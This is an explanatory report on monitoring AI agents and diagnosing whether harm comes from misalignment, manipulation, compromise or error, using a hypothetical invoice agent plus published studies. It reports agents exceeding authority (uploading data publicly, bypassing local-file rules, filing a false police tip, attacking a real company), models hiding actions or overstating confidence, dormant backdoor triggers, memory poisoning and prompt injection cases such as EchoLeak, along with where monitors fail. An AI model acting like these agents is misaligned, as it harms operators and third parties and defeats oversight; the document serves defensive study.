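Some monitors read the model's activations instead of relying on what it writes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that when early versions of Mythos Preview hid unwanted actions, researchers found internal activity associated with concealment and strategic manipulation, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. For the Mythos 5 incident, however, Anthropic says its analyses only weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. Evidence this weak can prompt a closer look at a run, but it can't establish what the model believed.

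## Harmful actions that look legitimate

If a monitor cannot determine what an agent intended from its reasoning or activations, it has to rely on the agent's actions, and harmful actions may look routine.

### Authorised, usual or useful

A reviewer can ask whether an action was authorised, whether it was usual, and whether it served the task. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another, as these actions by the invoice agent show.

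| Action | Authorised? | Usual? | Served the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes bank details after the accounts department confirms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads every supplier record for an audit the department requested | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asks about a genuine change, then makes it before the reply arrives | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sends a correct invoice to the department as a query, to shorten its own queue | Yes | Yes | No |

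A baseline shows only what is usual, so it would flag the harmless audit and miss both actions the operator would object to. The payment system's permission check would pass all four actions. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes this problem as a case where an agent's capability is broader than its intended authority.

An action can also help with the task and still be unacceptable. Bühler and colleagues describe two of the misaligned actions that OpenAI began to disclose in September 2026. In one, an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public website without authorisation, because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. In the other, agents building a spreadsheet together had instructions to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public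 file-sharing service.

Written rules settle whether an action is authorised only if someone thought to write a rule about it. Few operators would think to forbid an agent from sending the police a false murder tip, but *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents did this.

### The limit on any monitor

How well a monitor can work depends on how different loyal and disloyal agents look to it. Let P(x) be the probability that the monitor sees x when the agent is loyal, and Q(x) the probability when the agent is disloyal. The total variation distance between the two is

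TV = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

where the sum covers everything the monitor might see. The distance is 0 if the two agents look identical and 1 if they never look alike. For any monitor,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

The proof starts from the set of observations for which a monitor raises an alert. The monitor's true positive rate is the sum of Q(x) over that set and its false positive rate is the sum of P(x), so the difference is the sum of Q(x) − P(x). This difference is largest, and equals TV, when the set contains exactly the observations that are more likely from a disloyal agent than from a loyal one. A monitor that decides partly at random averages over several sets, so its difference can't exceed TV either. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves the bound for monitors that check one message or step at a time.

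Suppose the invoice agent works in 30 sessions a day, each covering six or seven invoices. A loyal agent changes bank details in 5 per cent of sessions and a disloyal one in 8 per cent. If the monitor sees only whether a session included a change, then

TV = ½ (|0.08 − 0.05| + |0.92 − 0.95|) = 0.03

A monitor that flags every session with a change has a true positive rate of 8 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. A larger model or a better threshold can't widen this gap beyond three percentage points using the same information, but a monitor that sees more of the session might.

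A test can make harmful behaviour look easier to distinguish from harmless behaviour than it will be in real use. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent trajectories, Hu and Wang's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.940 using only the length of each trajectory. Its performance fell to chance when the harmful and harmless trajectories had matching lengths.

### How evidence accumulates

Weak evidence can add up over many sessions. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that keeps a running total and stops as soon as the total is high or low enough. After each session, the monitor adds ln(Q(x) ÷ P(x)), which measures the evidence in nats:

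session with a change: ln(0.08 ÷ 0.05) = +0.470

session without a change: ln(0.92 ÷ 0.95) = −0.0321

If the agent is disloyal, the average gain per session is

0.08 × 0.470 − 0.92 × 0.0321 = 0.0081 nats

The evidence favours disloyalty by 100 to 1 once the total reaches ln 100, or 4.61 nats. That takes about 570 sessions (4.61 ÷ 0.0081), or 19 days. By then the agent will have made about 17 changes that a loyal agent would not have made. The wait varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 400 sessions.

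The operator sets the stopping points by choosing α, the acceptable chance of accusing a loyal agent, and β, the acceptable chance of clearing a disloyal one:

accuse at ln((1 − β) ÷ α), clear at ln(β ÷ (1 − α))

If both error rates are 1 per cent, the stopping points are about +4.6 and −4.6. A loyal agent's total falls by 0.0070 nats per session on average, so clearing the agent takes about 660 sessions.

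No test with the same error rates needs fewer sessions on average than Wald's. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies the test to checking agents for faults, gives an example in which an agent should pass 90 per cent of its trials. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109 to detect a fall to 80 per cent, while Wald's needs about 52 on average if the agent's pass rate is still 90 per cent.

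If only one agent in a thousand is disloyal to begin with, and 570 sessions produce evidence that favours disloyalty by 100 to 1, the odds are still ten to one that the agent is loyal. Most alerts about rare harm are false for the same reason: what they are meant to detect is so uncommon.

The method has been useful for detecting harm by people whose individual actions looked normal. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied it to deaths among the older patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them. The test could have raised the alarm well before anyone identified him as a murderer.

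### When the sequential test fails

Some agents do too little work for the evidence to accumulate. An agent that runs once a month would need more than 47 years to complete 570 sessions.

Sessions may also depend on one another. Suppose a bank closes and twelve of the company's suppliers change accounts on the same day. If the agent handles each change in a separate session, twelve of the day's 30 sessions are affected and the total rises by 5.1 nats, enough to flag a loyal agent. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a sequential test that allows for dependence between the scores in a run. An operator who used such a test on the invoice agent would still need to know how changes of bank details cluster.

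The calculation also assumes that the operator knows how a disloyal agent behaves. If such an agent changes bank details in 6 per cent of sessions rather than the assumed 8, its total will tend to fall and the test will probably clear it.

Finally, a disloyal agent may need only one session to do its damage, for example by diverting the company's largest payment of the year. The test counts that session as 0.47 nats of evidence.

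### Checking the agent's reasons

The operator can make each session more informative by requiring the agent to record a reason for every change of bank details, such as the ID of the accounts department's message confirming it. A program can then look up that message in the department's own records.

Suppose a disloyal agent's extra changes have no confirmation. In 0.1 per cent of sessions, a loyal agent's changes also have no confirmation, because a clerk forgot to file it.

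| What the monitor sees in a session | Loyal agent | Disloyal agent |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 92% |
| Change with a confirmation | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Change without a confirmation | 0.1% | 3.1% |

The total variation distance per session is still 0.03, because the disloyal agent acts normally most of the time. However, each change without a confirmation now adds ln 31, or 3.4 nats, of evidence, and the average gain rises to 0.077 nats per session. Reaching evidence of 100 to 1 takes about 60 sessions instead of 570.

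The improvement is clearer for a single change. Without the department's records, all changes look alike, so the distance is 0. With them, the operator can see that 2 per cent of the loyal agent's changes and 39 per cent of the disloyal agent's lack a confirmation, which raises the distance to 0.37. The operator can also hold every unconfirmed change until a person has checked it, without deciding whether the agent is loyal.

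This kind of check can cover a sequence of actions. Under one rule that Wang and colleagues describe for MI9, the system reports a violation unless a manager approves a bank transfer within 60 seconds of it being made. They also describe an agent that researches a market, consults a client, assesses the risk and makes a trade. Each step complies with the rules on its own, but the sequence breaks a policy that requires independent approval between analysis and trading.

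Unintended failures are further evidence that the choice of records matters. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), agents wrote programs that then ran without a model, along with checks meant to raise an alarm when something went wrong. The study changed the programs' environment so that some programs failed even though their actions remained valid. In four of five kinds of task, the checks missed at least half the failures, and no threshold made them a usable alarm.

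Adding checks on 32 further relations in the recorded data eliminated most of the misses, even when the researchers chose the relations at random. Explaining the purpose of the checks also helped. When the researchers told Codex that only a failed check would call it back, the share of failures its new programs missed fell from 69 to 6 per cent in an arcade game and from 95 to 0 per cent in a reporting task. Three open models still missed 84 to 100 per cent of failures.

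### Following data between sessions and agents

Actions that each look harmless can cause harm together. Suppose one invoice agent copies an account number from an unverified email into a supplier's notes. Three weeks later, another agent finds the number there and pays an invoice into the account. Neither agent's record looks odd on its own. If the software labels every saved account number with its source and whether anyone confirmed it, a monitor can see that the payment went to an unconfirmed account.

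Chu describes a similar problem with agents that keep a memory between sessions. A malicious document can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either time.

Hu and Wang tested attacks in which the harm appeared only after a system had combined the work of several agents. When every piece looked ordinary, a detector trained to recognise prompt injection had an AUROC of about 0.50 on individual pieces, no better than chance. Giving it all the pieces as one long text didn't help. A monitor that examined whether the pieces fitted together into a single object had an AUROC of 1.000. Tools that track data from its source worked only while the data's path remained visible.

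In full runs with four models, the attacks succeeded 58 to 100 per cent of the time when monitors checked only single steps. A monitor that could decode the combined result blocked all of them, but the researchers had specified which family of encodings it would face. The agents in these experiments assembled code within a single run, so the results provide little evidence about payments spread over several weeks.

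An agent can also leak secrets a little at a time. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that keeps a running estimate of how much secret information an agent has revealed in a conversation. The prototype doesn't cover secrets in tool-call arguments, which is a serious gap because agents often pass credentials there.

### Decoy records

An operator can also plant decoys that an agent would not need for any legitimate task. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea to the security researcher Lance Spitzner, who identified four kinds of "honeytoken": fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. In *Honeypots for AI Agents*, obormot argues that it is easier to define something a legitimate agent has no reason to do than to define everything it might do.

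For the invoice agent, a decoy might be the record of a fake supplier. Suppose a loyal agent opens it by mistake in 0.1 per cent of sessions, and a disloyal agent, searching for accounts to misuse, opens it in 5 per cent. The total variation distance is 0.049, not much more than the 0.03 for changes of bank details. But each opening adds ln 50, or 3.9 nats, of evidence that the agent is disloyal, so if it is, reaching evidence of 100 to 1 takes about 31 sessions on average.

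Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on small language models instructed to export protected records. The agent succeeded in all 20 sessions with a real key exposed and in none of the 20 sessions without a key. When Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a fake one, the agent again failed every time, but in 19 of the 20 sessions it used the fake key, which identified the agent and cut off its access.

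The decoy therefore helped with detection but did not prevent any additional thefts. An exploratory run also suggested that agents may ignore decoys that are not on the route they need. Since the agents had orders to steal, the study provides little evidence about how often decoys would attract a misaligned agent. An agent that diverts payments while processing ordinary invoices might never open the fake supplier's record.

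Decoys must also be things that ordinary work doesn't involve. The prototype in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* places fake credentials in the text the model reads and keeps the real ones in the software that runs the model's tools, so legitimate tool calls never need the fakes. A fake supplier is harder to keep separate from ordinary work, because an audit of every supplier record would include it.

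### Permissions that expose misuse

If the invoice agent can change any supplier's bank details at any time, a harmful change looks like a successful routine action. Instead, each time the accounts department confirms a change, it could issue a permission that works once and only for that supplier. The system would then refuse an agent's attempt to change another supplier's details, and a loyal agent should trigger very few refusals.

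Limits on amounts work the same way. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to make small retail trades that moves on to trades worth millions of dollars without exceeding its original permissions. A cap on the size of each trade would prevent this and record the attempt.

SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, recommends checking every action against the scope the operator agreed for the agent. If the agent's job is to read documents and draft replies, the system should block and report any attempt to send credentials to an outside address, whatever instructions the agent received. Bhushan also recommends narrowing permissions each time an agent passes work to another agent or tool. Both recommendations come from practitioners rather than experiments.

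Narrow permissions can't expose misuse that stays within them. For example, if the department confirms a change to supplier 0832's account number, the agent could still enter the wrong number unless the permission also specifies the new one.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Some harmful behaviour begins only under certain conditions. Someone may have planted it in the model during training, or the agent may behave well until the stakes are high enough or it believes nobody is watching. The trigger for the invoice agent might be an invoice above $1 million.

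Until the trigger appears, the agent behaves exactly like a loyal one. The total variation distance between the two is 0 and each session adds 0 nats of evidence, so no amount of ordinary work can reveal the problem. After 600 sessions without harm, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.5 per cent of sessions like these are harmful, but this bound does not apply to sessions with an invoice above $1 million if none of the 600 had one.

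Testing before deployment can help if it includes the trigger, but a random sample of old invoices will probably miss a rare trigger. The operator should therefore test rare but important conditions, such as very large invoices, new suppliers and an offline payment system.

The choice of test conditions affects how many failures a test finds. In one of the arcade games that Cao and colleagues used, five changes to the environment accounted for 187 of 295 failures. A test without those five changes would have missed most of the failures.

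Chu found no benchmark for trigger-conditioned threats to agents, but the same survey describes a benchmark covering eight ways to plant hidden behaviour in language models. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Chu counts only benchmarks that test complete agents.

Holding every change of bank details until it is confirmed would stop even the first one a dormant agent attempts. Requiring a person's approval for payments above a set size reduces the damage from triggers nobody anticipated.

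### Unusual work that should go ahead

A monitor that treats every unusual action as suspect will obstruct useful work. Cao and colleagues measured this by comparing two kinds of monitor. One learned the normal range of many measurements from 20 ordinary runs and raised an alarm when a program left that range. The other raised an alarm only when the number of successes fell below half its usual level. The table shows the share of failures each monitor missed and how often it raised an alarm about a program that still worked after the environment had changed.

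| Task | Missed: normal range | Missed: results | Needless alarms: normal range | Needless alarms: results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 5% | 7% | 69% | 11% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 18% | 9% | 58% | 0% |
| Adjusting the capacity of an online service | 0% | 8% | 52% | 0% |

The monitors missed similar shares of failures overall, but the one based on results raised far fewer false alarms. Operators should therefore measure whether the work succeeded where possible, but they often can't find out in time. The invoice agent's payments all appear to succeed, and the company may not learn that one went to the wrong account until the supplier complains weeks later.

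When results arrive late, someone has to investigate the unusual cases. A document from the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into a nurse's murder of babies at an English hospital, describes an analysis of death rates among the patients of 1,009 family doctors. Twelve doctors crossed the warning threshold between 1993 and 1999. Eleven worked in areas with more care homes for the elderly than average, which explained the deaths, and the twelfth was Shipman. Automatically suspending every doctor who crossed the threshold would have removed eleven innocent doctors along with him.

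Even a decoy can produce a false alarm. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy key it found instead, and lost its access for 15 minutes. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that the operator can easily reverse.

Whether to block an action depends on the cost of a mistake as well as the chance of harm. If blocking a harmless action costs c and allowing a harmful one costs L, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is greater than

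c ÷ (L + c)

Suppose holding a payment for a day costs $20 and a diverted payment costs $10,000. The company should then hold any payment with more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being harmful. Stopping the agent for a day to prevent the same loss would delay 200 payments and cost $4,000, so the company should do so only if the chance of harm exceeds 29 per cent.

Interrupting some actions can itself cause harm. Wang and colleagues warn that stopping a trading agent halfway through its work could expose its owner to losses that the remaining trades would have offset. They designed MI9's sequence rules to miss an occasional violation when events arrive late, because they consider halting legitimate work to often be the worse error.

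## Telling a misaligned agent from a manipulated or a compromised one

Holding a suspicious payment prevents a loss, but the company still has to work out what to fix. Suppose a monitor reports that the invoice agent paid three invoices from supplier 0832 into an account the company had never used. The payment system accepted all three, and the agent's token was valid.

### One alert, five possible causes

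Misalignment, manipulation, compromise or error could each have produced this log, just as each could explain a single change of bank details. If the cause was compromise, a thief may have made the payments with the agent's token, or someone may have altered the agent's prompt, code or weights so that the agent made them. These two forms of compromise need different remedies. An error can also start in a faulty tool rather than in the agent. *TraceAegis* gives the example of a clinic's tool that matches a cough to the psychiatry department with no attacker involved.

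| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | It does the same on clean invoices, as do other copies; prompt, code and weights match the approved versions | Take the model off this work, then retrain or replace it |
| Manipulated agent | Something it read contains an instruction to use the account; without the instruction, it doesn't pay | Remove the content wherever it is stored; limit what such content can trigger |
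| Stolen credential | The payments appear in none of the agent's runs, or came from an unknown machine | Replace the token and find the leak |
| Altered prompt, code or weights | A hash differs from the approved version, and no deployment record explains why | Restore the approved version and find out who changed it |
| Mistake | It rarely recurs in reruns, or stops once someone corrects a confusing record | Correct the data, tool or instructions |

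The wrong remedy can leave the problem in place. Replacing the agent's access token would stop someone who had stolen it, but a misaligned agent would carry on with the new one.

AEBA, the monitoring format proposed by Sharif, lists 13 threats, four of which could explain this alert: a stolen signing key, "insider-style" misbehaviour, a malicious replacement for the model or another component, and a parent agent that starts a child agent to do what the parent isn't allowed to do. Most of the others are attacks on the monitoring, such as forged or suppressed events. AEBA relies on deviation from the baseline to detect both stolen keys and insider-style misbehaviour, so a high deviation score doesn't show which one occurred. It also requires rules to detect a key being used in two places at once, which would suggest theft.

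### What the records can settle

Investigators can start by checking whether someone stole the agent's token, because that may take only minutes. They match each payment in the payment system's log to a tool call in one of the agent's runs. If no run contains the calls, or the calls came from a machine the agent has never used, someone has probably stolen the token. If the agent runs code, one of its scripts may have made the calls, so investigators should also check the host's own record before concluding that the token was stolen.

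Investigators can compare hashes of the agent's prompt, code and weights with those of the approved versions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes a process for investigating AI incidents that includes comparing the weights with a known good copy. Only someone who has the weights can make that comparison, so a company that rents its model must ask the provider to do it. A match shows that nobody has changed the files since approval, but someone could have planted a backdoor before then.

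If the credential and hashes are in order, investigators next need to find where the account number came from. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a tool that runs this kind of search before each action. At every step, the agent also lists the tools it would plausibly use next. If it chooses a tool that isn't on the list, ActGuard searches what the agent has read for passages that favour this tool over the most plausible one. If the tool is on the list, ActGuard searches for passages related to the action's arguments, because an attacker may change only an address. The invoice agent schedules payments all day, so its payment tool would be on the list, and investigators would search for the new account number.

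If investigators find an invoice with a line telling the agent to treat the account as confirmed, they have good evidence that someone tried to manipulate the agent, but the attempt may have had no effect. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried four styles of prompt injection on undefended agents running GPT-4o, and only 16 per cent of the attempts succeeded.

Investigators can compare the agent with its other copies. If all eleven invoice agents pay unconfirmed accounts on clean invoices, the fault lies in something they share, such as the model, the prompt or a common memory. If they do so only on the suspicious invoice, manipulation is more likely. If only invoice-agent-03 does it, investigators should look at its own memory and the emails it handled.

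The cause of an agent's misbehaviour is sometimes explicit in its written reasoning. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) describes an agent that revealed an account number because an attacker had planted a false rule in its memory. In its reasoning, the agent cited the rule as a requirement of US financial-reporting law. Four safety classifiers flagged nothing because they checked only the agent's output.

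This material is useful only if someone keeps it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that people may blame the wrong part of the system when an incident record contains only the final answer or action.

### Two incidents from 2025

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what manipulation might look like in the logs. Copilot answers questions by searching a user's emails and files. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider's email could make Copilot send internal data out of the organisation without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, so there are no logs of a real theft.

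If someone had used this attack against Copilot, the sign-in records would have shown the right user on the usual machine, and Copilot's code would have matched the approved version. The evidence of the attack would have been an outsider's email among the sources for an unrelated answer, followed by a request to an unfamiliar web address. To someone who saw only the answer, the model might have seemed to leak the data by itself.

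The Drift thefts of August 2025 were a case of compromise. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that connected the agent to customers' Salesforce databases. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that thieves used stolen tokens to export data from many of these databases between 8 and 18 August.

Because the tokens were valid, Salesforce treated the requests as Drift's own. But Salesforce's logs recorded where each request came from and what software sent it, and Google published network addresses and software names that customers could search for. The thieves had deleted some of their query jobs, but the logs survived. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. The thieves hadn't used Drift's model, so retraining it would not have helped.

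### Rerunning the agent with one thing changed

If the records fit several causes, investigators can rerun the agent in a test environment that returns the recorded results and makes no real payments, changing one thing at a time. If the agent stops attempting the payment when they remove the suspicious instruction, that instruction probably caused it. If it stops when they restore the approved prompt, an unauthorised edit is the better explanation. Misalignment becomes more likely if the agent still attempts the payment after each of these changes.

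Investigators should remove only the instruction in the invoice and any later reasoning that repeats it. If they delete the whole invoice, they also delete the new account number, and even a misaligned agent can't pay into that account. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) masks the agent's earlier reasoning because the agent may otherwise keep following an instruction it can no longer see in the invoice.

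MELON does the reverse and removes the user's task. If an agent is doing its job, its next action should depend on what the user asked for. If the agent is following an injected instruction, it should do much the same thing without the user's request. MELON therefore runs the model twice at each step. The normal run proposes a tool call. The masked run receives everything the agent's tools have returned, but with a neutral task, such as summarising the material and following any instructions in it. MELON stores the tool calls from the masked runs and compares each normal call with them. If a normal call is similar enough to a stored one, MELON stops the agent before the call goes through.

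MELON stores the calls because the two runs can start the injected task at different times. The normal run may finish part of the user's task first, while the masked run starts on the injected task at once.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. The table gives GPT-4o's averages over the four styles of attack. The last column shows the results for MELON combined with a simple defence that repeats the user's request.

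| | No defence | MELON | MELON with repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 16.06% | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 69.08% | 58.78% | 68.72% |
| User tasks completed with no attack | 80.41% | 68.04% | 76.29% |

MELON stopped nearly all the attacks, but on its own it also made the agent complete much less useful work, and it roughly doubles the number of model calls. It raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 harmless tasks, all of which required the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these requests are real security risks. But the invoice agent's whole job is to act on emailed requests. A masked run would probably try to pay ordinary invoices too, so MELON might flag the agent's normal work. Removing the suspicious instruction is a better test for this agent.

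The researchers also studied 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 73 per cent of them, the attack worked through what the agent told the user, for example by recommending an expensive purchase. MELON missed these because it compares only tool calls.

Later methods change the content as well as the task. When the agent is about to take a privileged action, the method from Kim and colleagues removes one piece of content at a time to compare how much each piece supports the action. If an untrusted document supports it more than the user's request does, the method cleans the document before the agent continues. *AgentSentry* (2026) runs four versions of the same step, with the task intact or masked and the outside content intact or cleaned.

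All these methods test whether outside content caused an action. If outside content didn't cause it, the agent could be misaligned or mistaken, or someone could have altered its prompt. When investigators aren't sure the prompt and code are intact, they should rerun the agent with approved copies of both. A replay can't help if someone used a stolen token to act as the agent, because the agent never ran.

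### What randomness does to a replay

A model can respond differently each time to the same input, so one rerun proves little. *AgentSentry* repeats each version of a step and calculates how often the action survives:

survival rate = reruns in which the agent takes the action ÷ all reruns

Suppose the invoice agent pays the new account in 8 of 10 unmodified reruns, but in only 1 of 10 with the suspicious instruction removed. If the instruction made no difference, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time. With 6 payments against 3, the probability would be about 18 per cent, so investigators would need more reruns.

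Rare behaviour is harder to test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped attacking a company after recognising that the company was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, for up to ten actions each time, it stopped attacking in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns. The original transcript alone would have made the model seem much more cautious than it was.

The same problem arises with rare harmful actions. If an agent makes a harmful payment in 5.5 per cent of runs, whatever it has read, then 20 reruns without the suspicious email have about a one in three chance of containing no harmful payment:

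0.945²⁰ = 0.32

Investigators might then wrongly blame the email, and it would take 53 reruns to bring the chance of that below 5 per cent. They should also run the unmodified version just as many times, because the payment might be equally rare with the email in place.

Zhu and colleagues avoided much of this randomness by setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This makes a test easier to repeat, but an investigator needs to know how the agent behaves at the temperature used in deployment.

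A small early difference can also change the course of a rerun. *AttriGuard* (2026) deals with this by keeping the recorded actions in place and asking the agent only for its next one. This isolates the effect of the changed content, but the recorded actions can push the agent to continue. Anthropic observed this with Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package during a cybersecurity exercise. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when researchers inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits just before its next turn, but in only 40 per cent when they inserted the reminder three turns earlier. If a harmful action persists in such a test, the recorded actions may be partly responsible.

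### Asking a model to name the cause

Reruns take time, so some researchers train models to diagnose a trajectory by reading it. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a family of small models that label where the risk in an unsafe trajectory came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. The eight possible sources include malicious users, instructions hidden in documents, corrupted tool results and failures inside the agent.

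On a benchmark with 250 unsafe trajectories, the best version of AgentDoG identified the right source 82.0 per cent of the time, compared with 41.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, the best general-purpose model tested. AgentDoG was much less accurate at identifying how the agent had failed, with 32.4 per cent correct.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports results on a newer and larger version of the benchmark. The original AgentDoG's accuracy in identifying the source fell to 46.8 per cent, while AgentDoG 1.5 reached 75.2 per cent and GPT-5.4 reached 33.6 per cent. The researchers also trained a variant to both detect and diagnose unsafe trajectories. It was their best detector, with 78.4 per cent accuracy, but it identified the right source only 24.1 per cent of the time. Operators therefore can't assume that a monitor that detects unsafe trajectories well will also identify their source correctly.

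These models also can't make some of the distinctions the company needs. The label for failures inside the agent covers invented facts, bad reasoning and misalignment, so it doesn't distinguish a mistaken agent from a misaligned one. A stolen token isn't among the original eight sources. The trajectories are synthetic, and their creators built them around the same labels the models have to predict.

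AgentDoG can also trace an action to a sentence. It first finds the steps that made the action much more likely, then scores each sentence in them:

drop = log p(action | full context) − log p(action | context without the sentence)

hold = log p(action | the sentence alone) − log p(action | full context)

score = drop + hold

A large drop means the action depended on the sentence. A hold near or above zero means the sentence alone was enough to prompt the action. Suppose the probability of paying the new account is 0.8 with the full context, 0.05 without the suspicious instruction and 0.6 with the instruction alone. With natural logarithms, the drop is 2.77, the hold is −0.29 and the score is 2.48.

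In one example, an applicant hid an instruction in a CV, which led a recruitment agent to schedule an interview. That instruction got the highest score. In another, a user asked an agent to send money to Zhang Wei, but the contact list contained three people of that name, and the agent guessed that the user meant a colleague. AgentDoG ranked this guess among the three most important steps, whereas the untrained version of the same model picked the later message that the payment had succeeded.

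These individual examples don't measure accuracy. The scores are also based on probabilities from AgentDoG's own small model, so they show what would have influenced that model. The agent under investigation may have responded to something else.

*The Misattribution Gap* tested three existing methods for finding the cause of a failure on 64 harmful runs, all caused by a false entry in the agent's memory. One method blamed a misaligned model in all 64. The mistake is understandable, because the log contained a forbidden output, no alerts and a memory entry that read like company policy. A company that acted on this diagnosis would have retrained a sound model and left the false entry in place. To avoid this, investigators need to know who wrote each memory entry and when, which the record of a single session may not show. Chu argues more broadly that a control on one layer of an agent, such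 as the model, can't detect an attack confined to another, such as its memory.

Investigators can also mistake a misaligned agent for a manipulated or compromised one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists poisoned data, backdoors, prompt injection, poisoned documents, jailbreaks, model drift and substituted models as root causes. A model that was misaligned from the start, without anyone's interference, fits none of these, so an investigator working through the list could spend weeks looking for a nonexistent attacker.

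### Changing what the agent believes

An agent that does harm because it has the facts wrong should stop when someone corrects it. Anthropic tested this with Mythos 5, which had said it believed it was in a simulation, by editing transcripts to cast doubt on that belief and rerunning them. A second model judged whether Mythos 5 still took the harmful action in each rerun.

The researchers tested Mythos 5 at two points before it uploaded the package. They made the environment look either more real, for example by adding realistic security certificates, or more like a simulation. At the later point, when they added signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns, whether the evidence looked real, looked fake or was unchanged.

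When one line of output indicated that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. It was therefore not determined to attack real systems, but its willingness to go ahead while it had good reason to think it might be attacking them is closer to misalignment than to an honest mistake.

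Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, already recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

| Edit to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

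With the notice in place, most of the remaining actions only read data. So Opus 4.7's behaviour depended largely on whether it thought it had permission, and clearer limits would have prevented much of the harm. It was still reckless, because it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

The company could do the same with the invoice agent by adding, in some reruns, a clear message from the accounts department that the supplier hadn't asked for a new account. If the agent stops paying, it may have misunderstood an earlier reply. If it pays anyway, a misunderstanding is a poor explanation.

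Such tests have limits. Edited evidence may look artificial to the model, and its earlier harmful actions remain in the transcript. The tests also show what changes the model's behaviour, but not necessarily what it believed.

### Cases with more than one cause

Agents that work together can mislead one another. Suppose invoice-agent-07 skips a confirmation and writes in a supplier's notes that the accounts department has approved the new account. Invoice-agent-03 reads the note and pays. Agent 03 acted on a false message, but no outside attacker wrote it. Investigators who stop at agent 03 will fix the wrong agent. They need to trace the message to agent 07 and ask the same questions about it, since it may itself have acted on a malicious email. Chu warns that one compromised agent can spread an attacker's instructions through a whole group because the other agents trust it.

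A parent agent can cause a similar problem by starting a child agent to do something the parent isn't allowed to do. The child's record may look like an ordinary assignment, so investigators have to read the parent's record too.

The order of events also matters. In the experiment with a peer that encouraged cheating, the cheating began before the peer posted anything, so someone who read only the later messages might have blamed the peer for it.

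Sometimes more than one explanation is right. If a casual remark in an email, such as "this account worked last time", is enough to make the invoice agent skip a confirmation, the company has a misleading email and an agent too willing to cut corners, and it should deal with both.

The harness can also contribute to an agent's harmful behaviour, for example if it lacks an instruction that the agent may stop. The research model in Anthropic's incidents began attacking other systems after its assigned target had shut down. Anthropic reran it from the point where it discovered that the target was gone, adding an instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every rerun.

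A diagnosis should allow for more than one cause. *AgentAudit* (2026) proposes a report that names the primary cause, any secondary causes and the affected components, and gives a level of confidence. For the two invoice agents, the primary cause might be agent 07's false note, and the secondary cause might be agent 03's failure to check it.

### Cutting access before the cause is known

The company should revoke the invoice agent's token before it investigates the cause. The agent schedules about 40 payments an hour, so a two-hour investigation would otherwise allow another 80. Revoking the token stops these payments whether the agent is misaligned, manipulated or mistaken, or a thief is using the token. Other first steps work only if the company has guessed the cause correctly. Shutting down the model doesn't stop a thief who has the token, and deleting a suspicious email doesn't stop a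 misaligned agent.

If the other ten agents have their own tokens, they will keep working. They may share the fault, so the company should at least hold any changes they make to bank details and any payments they make to new accounts. It should also copy the agent's memory, prompt and files before anyone restarts it, because a restart may erase the evidence.

Some causes will remain unknown. The operator may not have logged the run, or the provider may have retired the model, so nobody can rerun it. The evidence may also be split between organisations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the victim of an attack can see what an agent did, but not which company's model it runs on or who started it. In the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face had a record of the attack and OpenAI had found strange activity in one of its evaluations, but nobody could identify the source until the two investigations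 connected.

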